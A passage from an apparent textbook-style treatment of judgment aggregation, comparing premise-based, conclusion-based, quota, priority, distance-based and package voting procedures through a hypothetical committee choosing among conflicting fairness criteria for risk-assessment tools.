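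The two procedures can conflict more sharply when any one of several reasons would be enough to support the conclusion. List imagines a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, each for a different reason. Similarly, three members of a hospital board might all want a screening tool to have equal false negative rates. One thinks a missed illness is the tool's worst possible mistake, another wants to make up for the hospital's past neglect of one group, and the third expects the regulator to demand the criterion. If the board votes on each reason separately, each fails 1–2, so premise-based voting rejects a criterion that every member supports. The board could instead vote on whether at least one good reason exists, but that would amount to voting on the conclusion.

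The result also depends on how far the group breaks down the premises. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example in which a group must decide whether "A or B" and "C or D" are both true. Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, but majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D". The group therefore rejects the conclusion if it votes on the four simple propositions and accepts it if it votes on the two compound ones.

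The committee of nine could run into the same difficulty. Suppose that of the seven members who want equal false positive rates, four are concerned about harm to people who are wrongly detained and three about public trust in the courts. Of the six who want equal false negative rates, suppose three are concerned about the victims of later crimes and three believe that lenient mistakes should be spread evenly. No reason has more than four supporters, so none wins a majority. If the committee derived its criteria from votes on these reasons, it would reject both error-rate criteria and adopt predictive parity. If it instead treated the two criteria themselves as the premises and voted on each, it would accept both and so adopt equalized odds.

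Conclusion-based voting avoids this problem once the committee has settled what the conclusion is. A defender of premise-based voting can answer that some levels are more natural than others. In a court, legal doctrine determines which issues the judges must decide. A fairness committee has no such doctrine unless a statute or its own terms of reference supply one.

### Public reasons and private ones

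Pettit bases his argument for premise-based voting on his view of democracy. As Bovens and Rabinowicz report it, citizens should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons behind it. Votes on premises put those reasons on record. A flagged defendant could read that the committee thought the labels could be trusted, and could then produce evidence that they can't be. After a conclusion-based vote, the defendant would know the tally but would have no officially stated reason to dispute.

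List identifies two demands in this line of thought. A group should be able to justify what it does, and its reasons and decisions should fit together across questions and over time. We usually expect both from a reasonable person. Both matter for a committee that reviews one tool after another. If the committee requires equal false positive rates for a bail tool because wrongful detention is the main harm, a prisoner can ask why it did not apply the same reasoning to a parole tool.

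The opposing position, which List calls the "minimal liberal account", holds that a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on its basis. The hospital board has such an agreement. The designer of the screening tool can start work once told which criterion to meet, without knowing why the board chose it. A public declaration that the hospital neglected one group might also alienate a board member who supported the criterion on medical grounds. List presents the two positions as extremes, with most actual theories between them, and does not side with the minimal liberal account.

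Critics of premise-based voting can object that the published reasons may misrepresent the group. In the example about labels, the committee would give two reasons for a criterion that six of its nine members oppose, though only three members accept both reasons. Pettit replies by appealing to what he calls the collectivization of reason, the view that a group that accepts both reasons must hold itself, as a group, to what they imply. Its members may still think the criterion mistaken, but they can say which reason the group got wrong.

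That reply is more persuasive for a court than for the hospital board. A court has to show a losing party that it applied the law, while the board would have to abandon a unanimous decision because its members could not agree on an explanation.

A different worry about conclusion-based voting is that nobody can check the reasons behind a vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention the risk that members ignore the reasons they are supposed to consider or add private concerns. For example, a member might oppose a fairness criterion because a favoured supplier's product cannot meet it. Members can still discuss their reasons openly before the vote, which exposes poor arguments without forcing the group to adopt an official reason. However, discussion cannot prevent a member from concealing a motive.

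A committee can also publish some reasons and leave others aside. Following the philosopher John Rawls, List suggests that a group should publicly settle the reasons that people with different worldviews could share. List thinks the group should probably include clearly factual questions that are not too hard to resolve. Whether arrest records capture most offences is at least partly such a question. The committee should probably leave each member to judge whether unequal error rates offend human dignity.

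Nehring and Puppe offer another compromise, in which the group decides by majority and then looks for reasons that support the decision. This works if the link between reasons and decision is loose enough. Suppose the committee in the table agrees that it should require equal false positive rates only if false positives are the main harm, and that it must require them if the labels can also be trusted. If false positives are the main harm but the labels are doubtful, either decision is acceptable. The committee can then vote by majority on the criterion and on the main harm, and declare the labels trustworthy only if all nine members agree. With the views above, it finds that false positives are the main harm, makes no finding that the labels can be trusted, and leaves the criterion out, so its explanation is consistent with its decision. However, any one member can block a finding that the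 labels can be trusted, even if the other eight have strong evidence for it.

### Which procedure is more accurate

If the premises have correct answers, a committee may prefer the procedure that is more likely to reach the correct conclusion. Suppose three members each judge two premises, each judgment is correct with probability 0.6, and all six judgments are independent. The committee should adopt a criterion if and only if both premises are true. The table gives the probability that the committee makes the right decision.

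| Premises that are true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A majority of the three members is right about a given premise with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If both premises are true, premise-based voting succeeds only when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.648² ≈ 0.42. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote for the criterion only if they judge both premises true, which each does with probability 0.6² = 0.36. This procedure succeeds when at least two of the three vote for the criterion, which has probability 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³ ≈ 0.30.

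If only one premise is true, premise-based voting gives the wrong result when the committee accepts both. The committee accepts the true premise with probability 0.648 and the false one with probability 0.352, so it makes this mistake with probability 0.23. A single member makes the same mistake with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but conclusion-based voting gives the wrong result only if at least two members make it, which happens with probability 0.15.

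Conclusion-based voting makes the committee less likely to adopt the criterion, which improves accuracy when the criterion ought to be rejected and reduces it when the criterion ought to be adopted. Which procedure is more accurate overall therefore depends on how likely the premises are to be true. If each is true with probability one half, independently of the other, conclusion-based voting is right 73 percent of the time and premise-based voting 71 percent. Premise-based voting is more accurate when that probability is above about 62 percent.

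These overall figures can mislead. When each premise is true half the time, both are true a quarter of the time. A committee that always rejected the criterion would therefore be right 75 percent of the time and beat both procedures without considering any evidence. List makes this objection to summary measures of accuracy, comparing such a committee to a medical test that always comes back negative. He prefers to measure separately how often a procedure accepts a true conclusion and how often it rejects a false one.

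Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compare the procedures with a model of this kind. Their results depend on whether the committee must also be right for the right reasons. If it must, premise-based voting always does better, because it needs only a majority that is right about each premise, and the two majorities can consist of different members. Conclusion-based voting needs a majority of members who are each right about both premises. In the three-member example, the probability of being right for the right reasons is 0.42 with premise-based voting and 0.30 with conclusion-based voting, whichever premises are true.

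If only the correctness of the answer matters, and not how the committee reaches it, premise-based voting is still better in most cases. Conclusion-based voting can do better when the committee is small, its members are not very reliable and the premises are unlikely to be true, because members can reach the right conclusion by mistake. When one premise is true and the other false, a member who confuses the two still votes correctly against the criterion. Supporters of deliberative democracy may not value correct answers reached this way, since they want a group to know why its decision is right. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method, and on that definition conclusion-based voting may sometimes produce more knowledge.

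The gap between the procedures becomes very large in big groups. If each of 101 members is right about each premise 60 percent of the time, premise-based voting adopts a justified criterion about 96 percent of the time. Conclusion-based voting adopts it less than 1 percent of the time, because the members who get both premises right are rarely a majority.

But List also describes cases in which members can judge the conclusion more easily than its premises. In one, a space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe, and each expert would probably notice that something was wrong without being able to say which component was faulty. A panel that audits a tool could be in the same position. Suppose the tool violates one of three fairness criteria, and each panel member has a 60 percent chance of detecting a problem but is equally likely to blame any of the three. Only about 20 percent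 of the members will then think that any given criterion is violated, so a large panel that votes on each criterion will clear the tool on all three. A direct vote on whether the tool is fair would correctly find it unfair. List advises letting the group vote on the questions that its members are more likely than not to answer correctly.

These calculations assume that there is a correct answer, and a fairness standard may not have one. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some contexts the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. They think this view is often wrong, because people who lose a vote may regard the procedure as legitimate and still call the decision a mistake. A losing member of a fairness committee could well say this about the committee's decision on equalized odds. But such a complaint shows only that people argue as if there were a correct standard.

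Even if a correct answer exists, the calculations also assume that members are more likely than not to recognize it. For a factual premise, researchers can look for evidence of this, for example by comparing arrest records with surveys of victims to see how well members judged the labels. No comparable check exists for the claim that false positives are the main harm, so it is unclear what it would mean for a member to be 60 percent reliable on that question.

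The assumption that members err independently is doubtful too, since they probably all read the same briefing from the supplier. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that majorities remain more trustworthy than individuals if opinion leaders' influence is not too strong, but this does not help if the briefing is wrong.

Accuracy is therefore a good reason to choose a procedure when the disputed premises are mostly factual. The two premises in the committee of nine are fairness requirements, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either procedure there.

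### Voting insincerely

Premise-based voting violates independence, so members can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. The table shows a committee that has one member of each type from the committee of nine and votes on the two error-rate criteria as premises. The member who wants equal false negative rates and predictive parity votes insincerely against equal false negative rates.

| | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Rule |
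|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Equalized odds |
| One insincere vote | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 | Equal false positive rates and predictive parity |

The insincere vote gains one criterion the member wants but loses the other. Both rules differ from the member's own list on two of the three criteria, so voting insincerely is worthwhile only for a member who cares more about predictive parity than about equal false negative rates.

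In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. Under premise-based voting, for some combinations of views, a member can change the conclusion by misreporting a view on a premise. Whether members have an incentive to do this depends on what they care about. Reason-oriented members care most about getting the premises right. They have no incentive to lie, because a false vote on a premise can only move the group's verdict on that premise away from their own view. Outcome-oriented members care most about the conclusion, so they may gain from a false vote.

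Under conclusion-based voting, members cannot gain by answering falsely, because they answer a single question and a false answer can only make the result worse from their point of view. Dietrich and List point out that the procedure prevents manipulation by leaving the premises undecided. Their impossibility theorem for conjunctive agendas applies to rules that must settle every question, so it does not cover conclusion-based voting.

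They also prove that the two procedures lead to the same conclusion if every member is outcome-oriented. Under premise-based voting, such members do best by supporting every premise if they accept the conclusion and opposing every premise if they reject it. In the committee of nine, the four supporters of equalized odds would vote for both error-rate criteria, and the other five would vote against both. Each premise would fail 4–5, and the committee would adopt predictive parity, as it does in a direct vote.

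This weakens the argument from public reasons. The official record would show that a majority opposed equal false positive rates, although seven members support them. Citizens could contest the committee's stated reasons, but those reasons would result from tactical voting and misrepresent what members believe.

Manipulating the premise-based result takes some coordination in the committee of nine, because the closer premise passes 6–3. Both members who want equal false negative rates and predictive parity would have to vote against equal false negative rates. The result of a direct vote on equalized odds would change if one opponent sincerely changed sides. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes research on bribery, which asks how few members an outsider must win over to obtain a desired result. In the committee of nine, a briber could overturn the conclusion-based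 result with one vote but would need two to overturn the premise-based result. Conclusion-based voting may therefore be easier for an outsider to influence, even though it gives members no reason to lie.

Some researchers have explored whether the difficulty of working out how to manipulate a vote protects against manipulation. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that deciding whether a member can gain by lying under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof assumes that members want the group's judgments to differ from their own on as few propositions as possible. This difficulty offers little protection to a fairness committee voting on two premises, because each member has only four ways to vote and can check them all by hand.

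List places more hope in public discussion. People who argue openly for a criterion and then vote against it may damage their reputations, and working together may lead members to think about the group's interests. He also speculates that discussion may make them care more about reasons than results. His hope is most plausible for a committee that votes openly and will meet again. If the ballot is secret and the decision is final, members risk little by voting tactically.

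### The power to draft the ballot

Whoever writes the ballot can influence the result without changing anyone's mind or encouraging anyone to lie. According to *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Franz Dietrich has studied, under the name "agenda sensitivity", whether someone can control a group's judgments by changing the agenda. Judgment aggregation usually takes the agenda as given, but a fairness committee has to write its own. In the committee of nine, the drafter has almost unlimited power over the result.

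Three criteria can form eight lists, including the empty list. Each ballot below produces a different list from the same nine opinions. When two criteria serve as premises and both pass, the committee drops the third because it conflicts with them.

| Ballot | Votes | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The three criteria, each decided separately | 7–2, 6–3, 5–4 | All three, which no useful tool can meet |
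| Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates as premises | 7–2, 6–3 | Those two |
| Equal false positive rates and predictive parity as premises | 7–2, 5–4 | Those two |
| Equal false negative rates and predictive parity as premises | 6–3, 5–4 | Those two |
| Both error-rate criteria as one item; predictive parity | 4–5, 5–4 | Predictive parity |
| Equal false positive rates and predictive parity as one item; equal false negative rates | 3–6, 6–3 | Equal false negative rates |
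| Equal false negative rates and predictive parity as one item; equal false positive rates | 2–7, 7–2 | Equal false positive rates |
| The three pairs, each as one item | 4–5, 3–6, 2–7 | Nothing |

A drafter who knows the members' views can therefore choose the outcome first and then write a ballot that produces it. Some of these ballots would raise suspicion, such as one that treats equal false positive rates and predictive parity as a single item, because that combination has no common name. Treating equalized odds as one item looks natural because the term is established. But a drafter who wants either equalized odds or predictive parity can write a ballot that looks reasonable.

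This can matter even when drafters act in good faith. A statistician who thinks in terms of error rates may list them separately out of habit, while a lawyer who has read about equalized odds may list it as one item. The committee would adopt equalized odds if it used the statistician's two items as premises, and predictive parity if it used the lawyer's ballot. Its members might never notice that the wording had determined the outcome.

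List accepts that members' opinions alone do not determine what the group should decide, and he suggests choosing the questions and their priority by considering which mistake would be worse. He compares two courts in which three judges agree on a conclusion for three different reasons. In one, all three want to send a defendant to prison, but each thinks him guilty of a different crime. List would decide this case by the premises, so the defendant goes free. In the other, all three want to repeat a trial, but each finds a different flaw in it. List would decide this case by the conclusion, so the defendant gets a new trial. In both cases, the procedure he chooses protects the defendant.

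This principle gives less guidance to a committee choosing between equalized odds and predictive parity. Equalized odds protects people in group A who would not reoffend, because they would otherwise face a higher risk of a false flag. Predictive parity protects flagged people in group B, whose flags would otherwise be less reliable than those in group A. Since each criterion protects some defendants, the committee cannot choose between them just by aiming to protect defendants. The principle works better when the alternative to a criterion is no criterion, as in the example about labels. If leaving out a needed safeguard is the worse mistake, the committee should use premise-based voting, which adopts the criterion more readily.

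Members could also vote on which procedure to use, in the kind of metavote that Kornhauser and Sager proposed for courts. But once the nine committee members know each other's views, the four supporters of equalized odds have reason to choose premise-based voting. The other five have reason to choose conclusion-based voting if predictive parity matters most to them. The metavote would then split 4–5, as the vote on equalized odds did. If members choose the procedure and agree on the ballot's wording before they state their views on the criteria, they cannot easily tell which choice favours their own side.

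## Supermajorities, priority orders, closest sets and package votes

A committee that fixes its procedure before members reveal their views has options besides voting on premises or conclusions. It can raise the number of votes a criterion needs, take the criteria in a set order, choose the consistent list with the fewest disagreements, or vote on complete lists. Each procedure gives the committee of nine a rule that a designer can meet, but the rules differ.

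### Raising the quota

If the committee of nine requires seven votes to adopt a criterion, the three criteria cannot all pass. Equal false positive rates passes with exactly seven votes, while equal false negative rates fails with six and predictive parity fails with five. The committee therefore adopts only one criterion, although every member wanted two.

In the invented population, a supplier could meet this rule with the equalized-odds tool, which misses 20 percent of future reoffenders in each group. The supplier could also meet it with the tool that combines equal false positive rates with predictive parity, which misses 80 percent of future reoffenders in group A. The committee was divided over this choice, and under the quota the supplier makes it.

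The theorem condition the committee gives up depends on how it treats a criterion that gets fewer than seven votes. If the criterion counts as rejected, three opponents are enough to reject it, and the committee gives up unbiasedness. If rejection also takes seven votes, the committee gives up completeness and leaves two of the three questions open.

The second version can leave a criterion undecided even when the accepted criteria rule it out. Suppose that, of nine members, five want both error-rate criteria, two want equal false positive rates and predictive parity, and two want equal false negative rates and predictive parity. Both error-rate criteria pass 7–2, so no useful tool can also satisfy predictive parity. But only five members voted against predictive parity, too few to reject it, so the question officially remains open. Dietrich and List give a condition that closes such gaps.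 On this ballot, the quotas for accepting any two criteria, minus the number of votes needed to reject the third, must come to at least nine. With acceptance quotas of seven, five votes must therefore be enough to reject a criterion.

The quotas can also differ, as long as they add up to more than 18. Each row below uses the smallest permitted total, 19.

| Quota for equal false positive rates | Quota for equal false negative rates | Quota for predictive parity | Criteria that pass |
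|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8 | Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | Equal false positive rates, predictive parity |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | Equal false negative rates, predictive parity |

Someone who knows the members' views and sets the quotas can therefore obtain any of the three pairs. Dietrich and List note that many bodies require more votes for more important propositions, such as constitutional amendments. To do the same, a fairness committee would first have to agree which criterion is most important.

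Once the quotas are fixed, members cannot gain by lying. The drawback is deadlock, since any three members can block a criterion. List thinks supermajorities may suit groups with a strongly consensual culture, such as the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers. A body setting a fairness standard has good reason to require a supermajority if a mistaken requirement would be hard to undo and existing law gives people some protection.

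### Taking the criteria in order

Under a sequential priority rule, the committee votes on one criterion at a time, and earlier decisions bind later ones. Premise-based voting is a special case in which the premises come first. In the committee of nine, the first two criteria put to a vote both pass and together rule out the third, so any of the three pairs can be chosen, depending on the order.

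According to List, dependence on order can be justified because some propositions take priority over others, as constitutional law does over ordinary law, but it can also let whoever sets the order control the result.

Listing equalized odds as a separate item gives that person another way to influence the outcome. If the committee votes on it first, it fails 4–5. The committee then accepts equal false positive rates 7–2. Because it has rejected equalized odds but accepted one of its two halves, it must reject the other half, equal false negative rates, even though six members support it, and predictive parity passes. If the committee votes on the two halves first, it adopts equalized odds.

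Members can exploit the order too. Suppose predictive parity comes second and equal false negative rates last. If everyone votes honestly, the group adopts equal false positive rates, and then predictive parity by 5–4. A member who wants both predictive parity and equal false negative rates, but cares more about equal false negative rates, can vote against predictive parity. Predictive parity then fails 4–5, and equal false negative rates passes instead.

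Dietrich and List prove that the order never matters exactly when the same quotas, applied to all the propositions at once, would always give rational results. They also show that this condition is essentially equivalent to immunity to strategic voting. A priority order removes the inconsistency that separate majority votes can produce, but it makes the result depend on the order and on whether members vote honestly. With a quota of seven to adopt and three to reject, every order gives the same rule, but the committee doesn't need an order because these quotas already give rational results without one.

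A regulator may use a priority rule without meaning to. If it adopts one criterion this year and a second in two years, and then considers a third, the order in which it considered them becomes the order of priority. A priority order is easiest to defend if it has a basis outside the committee, such as a statute that already requires equal false negative rates in medical screening.

A committee without such a basis can use a ranked-agenda rule, described in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, which considers propositions in order from most to least supported. Here the committee would accept equal false positive rates (seven votes), then equal false negative rates (six), and so reject predictive parity.

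### The closest consistent list

Belief merging, a field of computer science, studies how to combine contradictory sources, such as databases or sensors, into one consistent set of statements. *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pigozzi 2006) applied its methods to judgment aggregation. Of the lists that satisfy the constraints, a distance-based rule picks the one with the smallest total distance from the members' own lists. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions on which two lists disagree.

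For the committee of nine, each figure in the table is the number of members who disagree with the list on that criterion.

| List | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Predictive parity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates, predictive parity | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Equal false positive rates only | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
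| Equal false negative rates, predictive parity | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Equal false negative rates only | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Predictive parity only | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| No criteria | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

Adopting all three criteria would cause only nine disagreements, but no useful tool can meet all three. The rule therefore adopts equalized odds, which causes ten disagreements.

Most researchers call this the median rule, and its version for rankings the Kemeny rule. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) equivalently defines it as choosing the consistent list with the most total support. Equalized odds has 7 votes for its first half, 6 for its second and 4 for leaving out predictive parity, for a total of 17 out of a possible 27. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) mentions a proof by Nehring and Pivato that only the median rule satisfies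 a set of general conditions, and reports no comparable result for other rules.

When the majority verdicts on the separate criteria are consistent, the median rule returns them. When all three criteria win majorities, it drops the least popular. This violates independence, because the result for one criterion can depend on the votes on another. Predictive parity fails here despite its majority of five votes, but it would have passed with the same five if equal false negative rates had received only four.

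The rule can also produce a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* finds that, in the contract case, the three judges' own positions tie with four disagreements each. One position makes the defendant liable and the other two do not, so the tie-breaking rule decides the case. A fairness committee with one member for each pair of criteria would face the same tie. It could rank all the consistent lists in advance to break such ties.

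### Manipulating the count

Distance-based rules that use the Hamming distance can generally be manipulated. On the three-criterion ballot, however, no single member can reduce the number of criteria on which the committee's rule differs from their own list by lying. An honest member already gives each criterion full support or full opposition, so lying can bring one verdict into line with their list only if it moves another out of line.

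Such an exchange can still be attractive. Two members want equal false negative rates and predictive parity. If one of them votes against equal false negative rates, equalized odds ties with the pair of equal false positive rates and predictive parity, at 11 disagreements each. If both do, the pair of equal false positive rates and predictive parity wins outright.

The drafter has more scope to change the result. If the ballot contains only equalized odds and predictive parity, the majority verdicts are consistent and the median rule adopts predictive parity alone. Adding a redundant item can also change the result. Suppose a committee of thirteen divides 5–4–4 among the same three pairs. On the three-criterion ballot, the equalized odds pair has 16 disagreements and each of the other pairs has 18. If the drafter adds equalized odds as a fourth item, its total rises to 24 and each of the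 others rises to 23, so equalized odds no longer has the fewest disagreements.

Duddy and Piggins object to this double counting. When two lists disagree on a conjunction because they disagree on one of its parts, the Hamming distance counts both disagreements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one list into the other. Going from equalized odds to equal false positive rates alone is then one change, whether or not equalized odds is on the ballot, so the totals in the committee of thirteen stay at 16, 18 and 18. The ranked-agenda rule also adopts equalized odds on both ballots, because the criterion's two halves have the most support.

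Dietrich and List have studied how a group should respond to new information. It could revise its old decision, or its members could revise their own views and vote again. Ideally both would give the same result, but for the committee of nine they can differ. Suppose new data show that base rates are equal, so that one tool can satisfy all three criteria. Each member's pair is still consistent, as is the committee's old rule, so nobody has to change anything. But if the committee votes again, all three criteria pass, and the median rule now adopts them all. A body that expects to review its standard in light of new data should decide beforehand whether it will amend the old rule or vote again.

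### Other ways to measure closeness

The committee could instead look for the consistent list closest to the majority verdicts, ignoring how large the majorities were. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) calls this the Slater procedure. Here the majorities accept all three criteria, and each pair of criteria differs from that list by one verdict, so the three pairs tie. Miller and Osherson proposed another method, which changes as few individual judgments as possible to make the majorities consistent. Removing predictive parity would require one supporter to give it up, while removing equal false negative rates would require two and removing equal false positive rates would require three, so this method adopts equalized odds.

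All these rules let a large faction outweigh a small one. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) examines two rules that do not. One minimizes the distance to the least satisfied member. In the committee of nine, the three pairs and the empty list tie under this rule, because each leaves someone two criteria away from what they wanted and no list does better. The other rule, which the paper proposes, minimizes the gap between the most and the least satisfied members. It picks the empty list, because every member is then exactly two criteria away.

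Equal disappointment makes little sense as an aim for a fairness standard, whose main purpose is to protect the people the tool assesses. It may be sensible in other settings, such as Botan and colleagues' example of a teacher who buys toys that no child much likes, to prevent envy. The rule also behaves strangely when all nine members want the same list. It declares every possible list tied, because each one satisfies all the members equally. Botan and colleagues prove that neither of their egalitarian conditions is compatible with full protection against manipulation.

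The median rule better suits a standards body with many criteria and no agreed order of importance. Before voting, the body should agree on the list of items and remove any that merely combine others.

### Voting on whole packages

The committee could also vote on complete packages. If each member votes for their favourite, equalized odds wins with four votes, ahead of equal false positive rates with predictive parity (three votes) and equal false negative rates with predictive parity (two). Dietrich and List call this the global plurality rule in their 2026 article. It treats members equally and always gives a consistent result if every package on offer is consistent, but it violates independence.

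Package voting is a distance-based rule. If the distance between two lists is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, the closest list is the one chosen by the most members. In the committee of nine, package voting must agree with the median rule because any two different pairs differ on exactly two criteria. Each pair's total under the median rule (10, 12 or 14) is therefore twice the number of members who wanted another pair.

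The two rules can give different results when members' lists differ in size. Suppose that, of nine members, three want equal false negative rates and predictive parity, two want equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, two want equal false positive rates and predictive parity, and two want only equal false positive rates. The first package wins the plurality vote, although it omits equal false positive rates, the only criterion that six members support. The median rule keeps equal false positive rates and drops one of the other two criteria.

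A plurality winner may also be unpopular with everyone who did not vote for it. Suppose all five supporters of predictive parity care about it most. In direct contests, equalized odds, the plurality winner, would then lose 4–5 to equal false positive rates with predictive parity and 4–5 to equal false negative rates with predictive parity. A run-off between the top two packages would correct this and adopt equal false positive rates with predictive parity.

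Run-offs do not always find a package that beats all the others, because there may be none. Suppose the four supporters of equalized odds care most about false negative rates, the next three about false positive rates and the last two about predictive parity. Each direct contest then has a clear winner:

- equalized odds beats equal false negative rates with predictive parity, 7–2;
- equal false negative rates with predictive parity beats equal false positive rates with predictive parity, 6–3;
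- equal false positive rates with predictive parity beats equalized odds, 5–4.

This is a majority cycle. Voting on packages prevents the committee from adopting an incoherent list, but the members' collective preferences among the packages can still be incoherent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, merging rules that use the all-or-nothing distance are immune to manipulation. That is plausible for members who care only whether the committee adopts exactly their own list, since voting for another list cannot help them. But members with a second choice may gain by voting for it. If the two members of the smallest faction switch to the list containing equal false positive rates and predictive parity, that list wins 5–4 without a run-off.

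Package voting works best with a few complete drafts that a designer has shown to be feasible. With three criteria there are seven consistent lists, and if members may propose any of them, three votes out of nine could be enough to win. A legislature choosing between two or three rival bills is less likely to pick one with so little support, particularly if it holds a run-off.

### How the work grows with the ballot

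Quota rules and plurality votes only require counting. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* confirms that quota rules and premise-based voting are easy to compute even on large agendas, in the sense that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The median rule is much harder to compute, at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which doubles with each new criterion. Three criteria make 8 lists. The 18 metrics in the catalogue that Kinney cites would make 262,144, which a computer can check easily, but the catalogue's 39 notions of fairness would make about 550 billion. Strong conflicts between criteria reduce the work considerably. If no more than two of the 39 notions could hold together, only 781 lists would be consistent.

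The hard part for a fairness committee is finding out which lists are consistent, which takes proofs like those behind Chouldechova's identity. Every procedure in this section except a high enough quota depends on such proofs, and setting the quota still requires knowing the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, checking in general whether an agenda is safe from inconsistent majorities appears to be even harder than computing the median rule, so a clerk can do it by hand only for a short ballot.

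Grandi's average-voter rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shortens the search by considering only the lists that members submitted and picking the one closest to the rest. A committee of nine therefore considers at most nine lists. The chosen list here again yields equalized odds, and at least one member is sure to endorse all of it.

The same pattern holds for rankings. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) finds that the Kemeny rule can be hard to compute with as few as three voters, so even a small committee may struggle to apply it if there are many options to rank. But recognizing a best ranking is easy when, for every pair of options, more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order. Majorities of that size cannot form a cycle, for the same reason that a quota above two thirds prevents three conflicting criteria from all passing.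 The majority ranking is therefore consistent, and no search is needed.

### One committee, many rules

The table applies every procedure to the same nine opinions. The run-off result assumes that the supporters of predictive parity care about it most.

| Procedure | What the rule requires | Condition given up | How someone could influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate majority votes | All three criteria, which no useful tool can meet | Collective rationality | Rewording the ballot |
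| Premise-based, with the error-rate criteria as premises | Equalized odds | Independence | Choosing the premises; voting insincerely on one |
| Conclusion-based, with equalized odds as one item | Predictive parity | Completeness | Choosing what counts as a conclusion |
| Seven votes to adopt, three to reject | Equal false positive rates | Unbiasedness | Setting the quotas |
| Seven votes to adopt or reject | Equal false positive rates, with the other two left open | Completeness | Setting the quotas |
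| Priority order, predictive parity last | Equalized odds | Independence | Setting the order; voting insincerely on an early item |
| Priority order, equal false negative rates last | Equal false positive rates and predictive parity | Independence | The same |
| Priority order, equal false positive rates last | Equal false negative rates and predictive parity | Independence | The same |
| Ranked agenda | Equalized odds | Independence | Merging items; voting insincerely |
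| Median rule | Equalized odds | Independence | Adding or merging items; voting insincerely |
| Closest to the majority verdicts (Slater) | A tie among the three pairs | Independence | Choosing the tie-break |
| Smallest distance to the least satisfied member | A tie among the three pairs and the empty list | Independence | Choosing the tie-break |
| Smallest gap in satisfaction | No criteria | Independence and unanimity preservation | Voting insincerely |
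| Average-voter rule | Equalized odds | Independence | Adding or merging items; voting insincerely |
| Plurality vote on packages | Equalized odds | Independence | Choosing the packages; voting for a second choice |
| Package vote with a run-off | Equal false positive rates and predictive parity | Independence | Choosing the packages; voting insincerely in the first round |

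## Tolerances, weights and dropping a criterion

The procedures compared so far all leave the conflict between the three criteria in place. A committee may instead be able to remove the conflict by allowing small gaps between groups, giving each criterion a weight, or concluding that fairness does not require one of them.

### Allowing small gaps

A rule can count two groups' false positive rates as equal if they differ by no more than a set number of percentage points, called the tolerance. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 percent, and a tool has a PPV of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups. By Chouldechova's identity, its false positive rates are 20 and 13 percent. With a tolerance of 10 points, the committee can require all three criteria, and this tool meets them.

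A designer can reduce the largest gap by spreading the difference over all three criteria.

| Base rates | False positive rates | False negative rates | PPV | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 20% and 13.3% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 6.7 points |
| 50% and 40% | 17.8% and 14.9% | 21.5% and 18.5% | 81.5% and 78.5% | 3 points |
| 50% and 20% | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 15 points |
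| 50% and 20% | 14.5% and 6.6% | 24% and 16% | 84% and 76% | 8 points |

The last two rows use the base rates of the invented population. With a tolerance of 8 points, the committee of nine could pass all three criteria by separate majorities and a useful tool could still meet them, provided the data predict the outcome well enough to reach these rates. COMPAS would fail even a 10-point rule, because ProPublica's data show gaps of 21 points in its false positive rates and 20 points in its false negative rates.

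However, a tool that flags very few people can easily meet a tolerance set in percentage points. In the invented population, a tool with a PPV of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 80 percent in both groups has a false positive rate of 5 percent in group A and 1.25 percent in group B. The gap is under 4 points, but people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. A designer can meet any tolerance above zero by flagging few enough people. The committee therefore also needs a minimum standard of performance, or a limit on the ratio between the two rates.

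### What real data allow

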